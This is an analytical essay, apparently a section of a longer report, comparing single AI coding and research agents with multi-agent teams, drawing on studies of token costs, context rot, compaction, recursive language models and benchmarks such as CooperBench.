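Agents in a team don't have to share everything. *Token Coherence* (2026) calculates that sending an 8,192-token planning document to five agents at each of 50 steps takes about 2 million tokens (5 × 50 × 8,192). Sending it once to each agent would take about 41,000. This saving is possible only if the document doesn't have to be in the model's input at every call. The paper argues that it doesn't, because agents in practice need only some of the shared material at any given step.

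Actual waste may be smaller. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that code-review teams of five agents used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and that 29% to 38% of this was context sent to agents that did not act on it. But unused context is easier to identify after a run than before it, and Yan argues for full traces because it is hard to know in advance which details will matter.

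When the budget is fixed, shared text also displaces reasoning. *PACE* (2026) gives the tokens left for each call as

(B − C) / (K × T)

where B is the total budget, C is what all the agents spend on instructions, role labels and repeated messages, K is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds. Suppose four agents have five rounds and 100,000 tokens, and 40,000 go on repeated text. Each of the 20 calls gets 3,000 tokens for reasoning. A single agent that spends 10,000 on its instructions has 90,000 left for one long call. The difference per call is dramatic but somewhat misleading, because the team's 20 calls add up to 60,000. The team's real loss in this example is 30,000 tokens, plus whatever it loses by reasoning in short pieces.

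### How Anthropic's researchers worked

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the software behind Claude's Research feature, which searches the web and other sources and writes a report to answer a user's question. The software runs a team of agents that share very little with one another.

The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, first makes a plan and saves it outside its context, since the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, each with its own part of the question. Each subagent searches, judges the results, adjusts its next query and eventually returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and starts more subagents if something is missing. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent finds the passage in the documents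 that supports each claim in the report.

The lead agent waits for every subagent in a batch to finish before it continues, so one slow search can hold up the whole job. In the meantime, it can't redirect the subagents, and they can't coordinate with each other. Anthropic accepted the delays because this arrangement was simpler to coordinate.

Early versions of Anthropic's system had problems similar to those Yan described. The lead agent started 50 subagents for simple questions, and subagents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist or distracted each other with updates. In one case the lead agent gave the short instruction "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. As with the Mario background, the subagents had too little information to know what the lead agent meant, even though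 the task was research rather than coding.

Anthropic changed the lead agent's instructions so that it would give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules for how many agents and tool calls to use. Under these rules, finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents. Anthropic doesn't report how many duplicated searches remained after these changes.

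### How much of the gain came from the team

A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. Anthropic did not publish the two scores. If the figure is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, and the maximum score was 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53%.

One task was to find all the board members of the companies in the information-technology sector of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team split up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed. Few tasks divide as easily, because a mistake about one company's board has no effect on the search for another's.

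Anthropic thought that agent teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. This means that predicting scores from token use would give a squared error 80% smaller than always guessing the average score. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95% of the variance.

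These percentages describe a correlation and don't show whether the tokens have to come from a team. In Anthropic's data, agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and agent teams used about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* (January 2026) puts the multiple at 3 to 10 for equivalent tasks. Anthropic does not report giving the single Opus 4 agent a matching budget, so the 90.2% combines the effect of dividing the work with the effect of doing more of it.

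But a single agent in June 2025 might not have been able to use four times as many tokens well. With a window of 200,000 tokens, it would have needed a good way to discard or summarise old search results. For a user who wanted the best available answer and didn't mind the price, the team may well have been the right choice.

Later results on BrowseComp suggest that single agents have closed much of the gap. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models, tested Claude Opus 5 with different limits on searching. It answered 35.8% of the questions correctly with one search turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25, all without a team. When Anthropic compared the two arrangements directly, the team's lead was small:

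| Model | Single agent | Agent team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |

The Opus 4.6 scores come from Anthropic's system card for that model, and the Opus 4.8 scores come from Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* page, which tracks published results. According to Steel.dev, Opus 5 then reached 90.8% as a single agent, with a 10-million-token budget and compaction at 200,000 tokens. BrowseComp is a different test from the internal evaluation, and scores above 80% leave less room for a team to improve. Still, the pattern is consistent with the idea that much of the original gain came from limits on single agents that better models and compaction have since relaxed.

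Anthropic largely agreed with Yan about software. It warned that agent teams were a poor fit when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. It added that most coding tasks have fewer truly parallel parts than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating and delegating in real time.

### Reading in parallel, writing alone

Within days, Harrison Chase, who runs the agent-building tools company LangChain, proposed a way to reconcile the two articles. Chase (2025), in *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, argued that agent teams are easier to build when they mainly read than when they mainly write. Conflicting writes usually do more damage than conflicting reads, because someone has to merge the writes into one coherent product. He pointed out that Anthropic's subagents gathered information in parallel while a single agent wrote the report.

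LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) explains that early versions of its research system had subagents write sections of the report in parallel. This was fast, but the sections didn't fit together. LangChain solved this by keeping the research parallel and giving all the findings to one model call that wrote the whole report. Its 2026 documentation still recommends that subagents do the research and the orchestrator write the report.

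The research stage stayed parallel because a single agent did worse on questions with several subtopics. When LangChain asked one to compare the approaches of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to AI safety, it searched for all three at once and received the results in one long block. It had to keep track of three unrelated lines of inquiry, and it tended to make fewer searches on each before stopping. Subagents therefore helped by keeping each topic in a separate context, as well as by searching in parallel. A single agent can also search in parallel by making several tool calls at once, as *W&D* proposes.

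LangChain's experience supports Chase's distinction fairly well, since the same developers tried both arrangements in the same product. But LangChain published no scores for the two versions. The product also wrote prose reports, which are still readable if a paragraph is repeated, whereas a program with two incompatible definitions of a price may not work at all.

Reading also involves implicit decisions. The subagents researching semiconductors had to decide which shortage to look into, and every subagent decides what to leave out of its findings. According to jxnl.co, read-only subagents can also return conflicting information, which the main agent must resolve without the full context. For example, one subagent might report that a function returns pence, while another, relying on an outdated comment, reports pounds. The main agent at least receives both reports before it writes anything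 and can check the function itself.

Agents can sometimes divide the work of writing code. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that agents can build a website's visible pages and the server behind them in parallel if a well-defined contract specifies how the two communicate. It advised against giving the planning, coding and testing of one feature to different agents, even though a tester mostly reads. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, roles similar to those in ChatDev, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. However, a subagent that only runs the tests and reports the results works well, because it needs to know very little about how the code was written.

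The number of unsettled decisions the parts share is probably a better guide to dividing work than whether the task is reading or writing. Lists of board members share almost none, the parts of a website with a good contract share a few, and a bird and its background share many. Searches tend to involve fewer shared decisions than code does, which is why Chase's rule often gives the right answer. But these decisions are hard to count in advance. Destefanis and Aste's eight-step invoice calculation probably looked easy to divide, but the agents had to decide how to round a number.

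## 2025 to 2026: how well one agent uses a long context

A single agent avoids conflicts between teammates because one context holds everything it has read and decided. This only helps if the model uses that context well. Long jobs also outgrow the context window, and the agent then has to continue from a summary of its own work.

### How much text fits

The largest context windows on general sale have held about a million tokens since early 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached that size. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched it in 2025, and Meta advertised 10 million for Llama 4 the same year. In July 2026 Barbaste and colleagues gave a maximum of one million for Anthropic's Claude 4 family, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, has the same limit. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepts 272,000. A leading model in 2026 therefore typically accepts between a few hundred thousand and a million tokens. If a line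 of code averages ten tokens, a million tokens hold about 100,000 lines, but in an agent's trace the code shares that space with test output, search results and the agent's own messages.

Developers of coding agents disagree about how much of the context window to use. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI starts compressing the conversation once it fills half the model's context window. Pi, a minimal open-source agent, waits until 16,384 tokens remain. With a million-token window, Gemini CLI would start compressing at 500,000 tokens and Pi at about 984,000. The cost of long traces may explain part of the difference.

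### Chroma's test of length alone

A model may accept a long input and still use it poorly. For years the standard check was the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which an experimenter hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. Models get near-perfect scores, but the question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, so the task is close to a keyword search.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) made the test harder and tried to isolate the effect of length. Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It kept each question and hidden sentence fixed and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around them, so a harder question couldn't explain a drop in the score. It tested eight lengths and placed the sentence in eleven positions.

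Every model got worse as the input grew. Scores fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence had less in common, even though the better models could match the same pairs in short texts. Scores also fell when the input included a similar sentence that didn't answer the question. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week, and the added sentence was about a college *professor's* advice or a classmate's *worst* advice. Adding four such sentences lowered scores further, and the drop tended to be larger in longer inputs. The models did better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences into a meaningless order, and Chroma has no explanation for this.

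Another experiment used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, while the passages needed to answer averaged about 300. All the models did better with only the relevant passages. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the dates weren't there.

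Chroma sells tools for selecting relevant text, so it had an interest in finding that models need them, but it released its code for others to check. Its result about distractors is probably the most important for programming. After a few failed attempts, an agent's trace may contain three versions of the same function and several outdated error messages, all resembling the information the agent needs. But Chroma didn't test such traces, and the models it did test are now several generations old, so the sizes of the declines it measured don't apply to current models.

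The cause is also uncertain. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out that a transformer, the design behind these models, can relate every token to every other. This gives *n*² relations for *n* tokens, so ten times as much text means a hundred times as many relations. Training data also contains fewer long texts than short ones. Anthropic therefore expects performance to decline gradually as the context grows, rather than fail suddenly at some length. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report a test of it.

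### The usable length depends on the task

Later measurements suggest that how much text a model can use depends on the task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5 on tasks that need different amounts of the input. GPT-5 did well at finding one hidden sentence in very long texts, but scored 44% on OOLONG, where the model has to sort nearly every entry in a 131,000-token list into categories and then answer a question about the totals.

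Zhang and colleagues also wrote a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, whose questions are about pairs of entries. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the list's length. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on lists of 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window.

Programming includes all these kinds of work. Finding the function that calculates tax is like searching for a hidden sentence. A single context is also meant to help an agent keep a program consistent, for example by checking that all its parts match one another in using pence for prices. That task is closer to OOLONG-Pairs, so a single agent may miss a contradiction between two files even with all the relevant code in its window.

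Evidence on the newest models is encouraging but less controlled. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), earlier Claude models sometimes needed instructions repeated, or followed those at the end of the context more readily than those at the start. Anthropic deleted the repetitions and removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. However, the company published no scores, and standing instructions are a small part of a long trace.

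For long sessions, Opus 5's high BrowseComp score with compaction is more informative. Compaction evidently does little harm when the agent is looking for one obscure fact, because the agent can write the fact down once it finds it, but software work has many more details to preserve. Without a test as controlled as Chroma's, it is still unclear how far context rot has receded in the models of late 2026.

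### How one coding agent outlasts its window

Suppose a single agent is adding invoices to an online shop, and the work will take several context windows. It can start by reading as little as possible. Anthropic recommends that agents keep file paths, search queries and links in their context and load the contents only when they need them. Claude Code loads a file of project instructions at the start and finds everything else by searching. Here it would open the pricing code but not the shipping code. However, each search takes another step, and the agent can miss a rule in a file it had no reason to open.

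As the trace grows, the harness can delete old tool results. Anthropic suggests dropping results that the agent can fetch again but keeping a record that it made the call. If the agent rereads a file, it gets the current version, so it may lose an earlier version that it needed for comparison.

Eventually the harness compacts the trace. Barbaste and colleagues found that seven of their eleven systems have a model write a summary once the trace passes some threshold. Claude Code starts about 13,000 tokens before the usable window ends. It replaces images with markers, groups the messages by round, asks the model for a summary, and then restores up to five files to the context. Anthropic wants the summary to preserve design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and to leave out redundant tool output. It warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details that matter only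 later. For example, the agent might notice that one old customer pays in euros and need that fact three windows later, when it writes the code for refunds.

Repeated compaction adds to the risk because each new summary builds on the last one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction. After ten compactions its chance of survival is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

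OpenCode, another coding agent, gives the model the previous summary and asks it to keep what is still true and remove what is outdated. That may raise the 95%, but it can't bring back a detail that an earlier summary left out. The calculation overstates the loss of details that the agent can also find in the code. Some harnesses also keep the old text. When Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, compacts a conversation, it closes the session and links a new one to it. The agent can search the old sessions, but only if it suspects that there is something to look for.

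The agent can also keep notes as it works, such as a to-do list or a file of decisions, and read them after a compaction. In Anthropic's example, a Claude model playing Pokémon kept maps, combat strategies and exact counts of its in-game training over thousands of steps. A coding agent might note which invoice features are finished and why it rejected a certain library. The notes may have to be short, as in Hermes, which limits its main memory file to 2,200 characters.

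Notes contain only what the agent thought was important when it wrote them. As Anthropic puts it, Claude has to "decide what’s worth remembering before it knows what’s next". Notes can also go out of date. If someone changes a tax rate in the code but not in the notes, the agent may later mistake the new rate for an error and change it back.

For very long jobs, a harness can end the conversation and start a new session on the same files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts who arrive with no memory of the previous shift. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of Anthropic's work, lists the resulting problems as incomplete features, duplicated work and projects declared finished too soon. Cemri and colleagues recorded very similar failures in agent teams, where repeating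 a finished step was the most common type.

Anthropic's solution was to prepare the handover before coding began. An initial session turns the request into a list of features, sets up a version-control repository and creates a progress file. Each later session makes some progress and leaves the code in a clean state for the next. An engineer quoted by InfoQ (2026) also credits a start-up script that gives every session a working application. A new session avoids the clutter of a long trace, but it has to use tokens to understand the existing project. It also loses the reasons behind the code unless an earlier session wrote them down.

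Some of these measures are specific to a model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it approached its context limit, and that Anthropic added context resets to the harness in response. Anthropic now uses this as an example of an assumption about a model's weaknesses that can become outdated as models improve.

### A model that calls itself

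A Recursive Language Model (RLM), a design by Zhang and colleagues, stores a long input as a variable in an interactive Python session and never loads the whole input into one context. For example, the input might be a list of 3,000 questions, and the user might want to know whether more of them have a number or a place as the answer.

The main model receives only the length of the input, its opening and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes a loop that splits the list of questions into batches of 50 and sends each batch to a separate model call for labeling. The program stores the labels in a second variable and counts them. The main model sees only a shortened version of anything the program prints, so its context stays small. The run ends when the main model stores its answer in a variable named `Final`.

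Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the RLM's main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the model calls it made. They compared this RLM with GPT-5 alone, with an agent that repeatedly compacted its context, and with OpenCode given the input in a file. They also tested the RLM without further model calls, and with called models that could open Python sessions and call models themselves.

| Method | Questions about a code repository | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
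|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Input length in tokens* | *23,000 to 4.2 million* | *6 to 11 million* | *131,000* | *32,000* |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

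GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus, which asks questions about a collection of 1,000 documents, because the documents didn't fit in its context window. Keeping the text outside the context accounts for most of the improvement there and on the code repositories. The RLM does nearly as well without recursive calls, and OpenCode with the text in a file does slightly better than the RLM with one level of recursive calls. Recursion matters much more on OOLONG, where the answer depends on almost every line. Without recursive calls, the main model tended to search for keywords instead of reading each entry.

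The comparison with compaction is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues used the small GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money. With one level of calls, the RLM cost more on average than GPT-5 alone on OOLONG questions ($0.43 against $0.14 per question), but less than the agent with compaction on repository questions ($0.11 against $1.31).

Dividing the work further didn't help every model. Zhang and colleagues found that allowing Qwen3-Coder one level of calls lowered its score on code repositories from 66 to 56, and allowing a second level lowered its OOLONG score from 48 to 26. They blame the poor results at greater depth on Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which spread when the calls also had to write programs. Training may fix some of these problems, since a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved by a median of 28% across the four tasks after training on 1,000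 examples of RLM behaviour from unrelated work.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two other models and got mixed results. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 with one level of calls, while Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 to 60.0. DeepSeek's zero is misleading because the model found answers but wrote them in the wrong format. A second level lowered both models' scores. Wang used 20 questions per condition, ran each once and chose shorter texts than Zhang and colleagues did, so the exact scores are unreliable. Still, Kimi K2's 27-point fall is a good reason to doubt that division helps a model that can already handle the text.

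Wang also describes a task that involved finding "special magic numbers" in a text. DeepSeek, with two levels of calls, answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics but had nothing to do with the text. The model had lost track of the passage somewhere in the chain of calls, much as Yan's subagent lost track of which game it was building.

How a problem is divided also matters, and dividing it badly can be much worse than leaving it whole. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as an RLM, and 65.6% as an RLM with hints about how to divide the problems. Without the hints, however, the RLM scored lower than GPT-5.2 alone on mathematics (5.6%, down from 26.0%) and computer science (11.0%, down from 40.4%).

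RLMs avoid conflicting edits because the calls don't edit anything in common. The input stays the same, each call returns a value, and one program combines the values. The calls can still make inconsistent decisions. One might label a question about the languages of the Sioux as asking for an entity, while another labels a similar question as asking for a description. That mistake changes a count of 3,000 questions by only one, but a similar mistake in code can do more damage, since two functions that handle prices inconsistently can make every invoice wrong. None of the tasks in the table involved changing code.

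### What an agent passes to its later self

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design in which the model reads only the "active frame", the local context of the subproblem it is working on. An ordinary language model predicts the next token from the whole sequence so far. When the recursive model finishes a subproblem, it passes the answer to the parent without any of the working. Compaction does something similar within a single agent, whose later steps receive the conclusions of earlier ones without most of the reasoning.

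Subagent summaries and compaction both lose most of the detail. Anthropic says that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Hermes compacts at around half its window and limits the summary to 5% of the window or 12,000 tokens, whichever is less. With a window of 200,000 tokens, it would summarize most of a 100,000-token trace in no more than 10,000 tokens and keep the first three messages and the most recent ones in full. The agent that continues after compaction therefore gets more than an orchestrator gets from a subagent.

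Like Yan's single agent, it can look up some of that detail in the finished work, and nobody else is changing the code in the meantime. But finished code doesn't show what the agent tried and abandoned. If the agent removed a library because it failed on Windows, and the summary omits this, the agent may well install it again. A teammate that was still running could answer a question about the library, but a single agent can look up what it did earlier only if the harness kept a searchable record.

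Losing context can occasionally be useful. Cognition found that code review worked best when the reviewer shared no context with the programmer beforehand. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) attributes this partly to context rot. But when the programmer loses context, it loses decisions that the rest of the work has to be consistent with.

A single agent therefore does a long job as a series of handovers from one context window to the next, and their number depends on the size of the task and the window. An experiment whose tasks fit comfortably in one window compares a team with a single agent at its best, and the single agent may lose some of its advantage on a job that needs ten compactions.

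## December 2025 to March 2026: controlled measurements of the coordination loss

Three studies published between December 2025 and March 2026 compared single agents with teams built from the same models on the same tasks, which the audit by Cemri and colleagues did not do. In two of them, the agents wrote pieces of code that had to fit together, and most teams had success rates between a third and just over half lower than the single agent's. The other study covered six very different kinds of task, and the teams' results ranged from much better than the single agent's to much worse.

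### Gains in financial research, losses in planning

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the tools and task instructions the same. The numbers below come from the paper's 2026 revision, which covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set.

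Each team had three working agents. In an independent team, the agents did not communicate, and a final step joined their answers end to end without comparing them. In a debating team, they discussed the task over three rounds and settled on an answer together. In an orchestrated team, an orchestrator directed them for up to five rounds. A hybrid team also had an orchestrator, but its working agents could send one another a limited number of messages.

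| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | orchestrated, +81% | independent, +57% |
| Searching for information (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | debating, +9% | independent, −35% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | debating, +6% | independent, −11% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | independent, +2% | orchestrated, −19% |
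| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | hybrid, −2% | independent, −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | hybrid, −39% | independent, −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so the 81% gain in financial research is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

Financial research divides easily among agents. One can study regulation and news, another a company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, and none needs the others' findings to start. PlanCraft tasks are harder to divide. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, so it had to exchange messages about a recipe lookup and an inventory check that a single agent can do quickly.

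Kim and colleagues say that every arrangement had the same computing budget, but their own figures suggest that the teams had more. A single agent could take up to 10 steps, while the three subagents of an orchestrated team could take up to 45 in total (3 × 3 × 5). On average, single agents took 7.2 turns, orchestrated teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Single agents and orchestrated teams had nearly the same success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the orchestrated teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

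The unequal budgets make the teams' losses more convincing, because the teams did worse despite doing more work. But they make the gain in financial research harder to interpret, as with Anthropic's research system, because a single agent with three times the budget might have closed part of the gap.

### How much of the study concerns code

Code makes up a small part of these results. Kim and colleagues tested each model on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 20 from Terminal-Bench, compared with 50 to 100 from each of the other sets. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench together account for about a tenth of all attempts, and Terminal-Bench also covers system administration and security.

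On SWE-bench Verified, the percentages in the table come from very small differences. Across nine models, the published scores add up to 94 of 180 tasks solved for single agents, 92 for hybrid teams, 91 for orchestrated teams, 89 for debating teams and 80 for independent teams. Independent teams had no way to choose the best of their three answers, so their result isn't surprising. The other teams solved two to five fewer tasks than the single agents, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also found many faulty tests in this benchmark.

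The loss may have been so small because the task lets a team share the search for the fault and leave the repair to one agent, much as Chase recommended. The drop on Terminal-Bench was larger, from 62 tasks for single agents to 50 for orchestrated teams.

Adding an orchestrator also helped a weaker model but hurt a stronger one. GPT-5 nano solved 1 of the 20 SWE-bench tasks alone and 7 with an orchestrator, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 alone and 10 with one. Kim and colleagues concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

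### A formula for choosing a team

The 45% threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 combinations. It predicts the success rate from quantities such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the single agent's score. The part that describes the effect of team size is

0.040 × A − 0.236 × P × A

A increases with the number of agents, and P is the single agent's score. Both are on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. More agents help as long as 0.040 − 0.236 × P is positive, which is true when P is below 0.17. That corresponds to a single-agent success rate of roughly 45%.

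On the two computing task sets, the threshold correctly separated gains from losses in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, but chance would produce some of that agreement. With only 20 tasks, a model that happens to do badly alone will usually look better in at least one of four teams, and one that happens to do well alone will usually look worse.

Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less than that suggests. When they allowed for the tendency of results from the same task set to resemble one another, the term that combines the single agent's score with team size was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The single agent's score by itself remained significant, but this only shows that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. The effect is still plausible, since a high score leaves less room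 for improvement, but there is little reason to trust the exact threshold.

The formula predicts about 37% of the variance in results it was not fitted to. A much simpler version, which uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, predicts 36%, so the detailed measurements of messages, overhead and errors added almost nothing to the formula's predictions.

The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but those came from the same six task sets. Kim and colleagues then tried it on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. It chose the hybrid team every time, but that team never came first. The best team still raised scores on that task, by 3 points for GPT-5.2 and 14 for each of the Gemini models.

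The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for debating teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for orchestrated ones. The factor estimates, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause, so 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference between teams to checking, since an orchestrator can catch a subagent's mistake before it reaches the final answer.

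Actual failure rates differ far less. Across all six task sets, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, orchestrated teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%. Independent teams therefore failed 1.18 times as often as single agents. The larger number is also hard to understand because the study counted no coordination failures in independent teams, whose members never communicate. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect on success once the other measurements were included.

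### Two agents add features to the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether two agents can write code that fits together. SWE-bench hardly tests this, because each of its tasks has one fault to repair. Each of CooperBench's 652 tasks consists of a version of an open-source library and two features to add to it. The researchers based the features on real changes to 12 libraries and wrote the tests by hand. To ensure the features were compatible, they also wrote code containing every feature in a group and passing all the tests. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

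Each agent reads the description of only one feature. It works on its own copy of the code and can take up to 100 actions. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the recipient's context at the next step, but neither agent can open the other's files. After both finish, the benchmark merges their changes and runs hidden tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

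| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 tasks (48%) | 183 tasks (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues give two summaries of the loss that don't quite agree. One is that pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeed about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent. The other, in the abstract, is that success rates are 30% lower on average. Including the other three models could well lower the average loss, since the weakest model rarely succeeded even alone, but the counts don't produce 30% by any obvious method. The five relative losses average 43%, the pooled loss is 46%, and the average difference is 15 percentage points.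 Because the paper doesn't explain the 30%, the counts are the better measure of the loss.

The loss is too large and consistent to be chance, and it occurred even though the pairs had the larger budget, up to 200 actions between them. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. The single agent usually failed on very hard tasks too, and Khatua and colleagues suggest that on very easy ones the paired agents had more effort to spare for coordination.

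In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks must have been unusually easy, since even the best pairs solved under 30% of the full benchmark. Some decline would happen even without coordination problems, because more parts have to be right.

The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If agents succeeded independently of each other, the two-agent result would mean that each succeeds 82.8% of the time, so three agents would all succeed about 57% of the time and four about 47% (0.828⁴). If instead each pair of agents had an independent 68.6% chance of being compatible, three agents, which form three pairs, would succeed about 32% of the time, and four agents, which form six, about 10% (0.686⁶). The measured rates are between these two predictions, so the damage grew faster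 than the number of agents but more slowly than the number of channels in Brooks's formula. This is only a rough indication, because the test used 46 tasks from three groups of features.

### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages. Messaging reduced merge conflicts. With a plain Git merge, 20.4% of GPT-5 pairs passed all the tests with messages and 13.9% without. CooperBench also tries to repair failed merges, first by keeping both agents' lines and then by using a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. After this step, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without messages, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs did slightly worse with messages (25.9%) than without (27.3%).

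So the messages mostly prevented conflicts that a simple tool could have repaired afterward. In a project without such a tool, they would have raised GPT-5's score by 6.5 points. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication.

Khatua and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two kinds of agreement. Agents can agree on where to edit, by assigning files and lines, or on what to build, by settling how the code will behave. The pairs were fairly good at agreeing on where to edit. Those that shared a plan in their first message had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others, and pairs without conflicts mentioned more line numbers and file paths. But two agents can edit only their assigned lines and still write code based on different assumptions.

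One failed exchange concerned Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. Its `groupby` filter sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and leave it off by default to match another Jinja filter. The second agent had to add a `reverse` option, which puts the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the same list of options at the top of the function, so two separate edits would cause a merge conflict.

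The agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words. The first said it would edit lines 1161 to 1230, the second offered to wait, and the first explained where to insert `reverse`. To avoid a conflict, the second agent then put both options in its own copy. Its status message listed the new options with `case_sensitive=True`, which is the wrong default, although the first agent had already given the correct one. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and they failed the task.

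Like the invoice teams, the Jinja agents communicated at length about a problem that one sentence could have resolved. They had even written that sentence, but neither agent compared it with the later message.

The agents' emphasis on line numbers came partly from their instructions. Khatua and colleagues told the agents that they must prevent merge conflicts, asked for exact line ranges and suggested dividing files into sections that don't overlap, but gave almost no guidance on agreeing how the code should behave. The researchers had revised the instructions several times and found that wording made only a marginal difference, but the revisions they describe mostly concerned preventing conflicts and sending status updates. Agents told to agree first on every name, default and return value might do considerably better.

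### Promises that the other agent couldn't check

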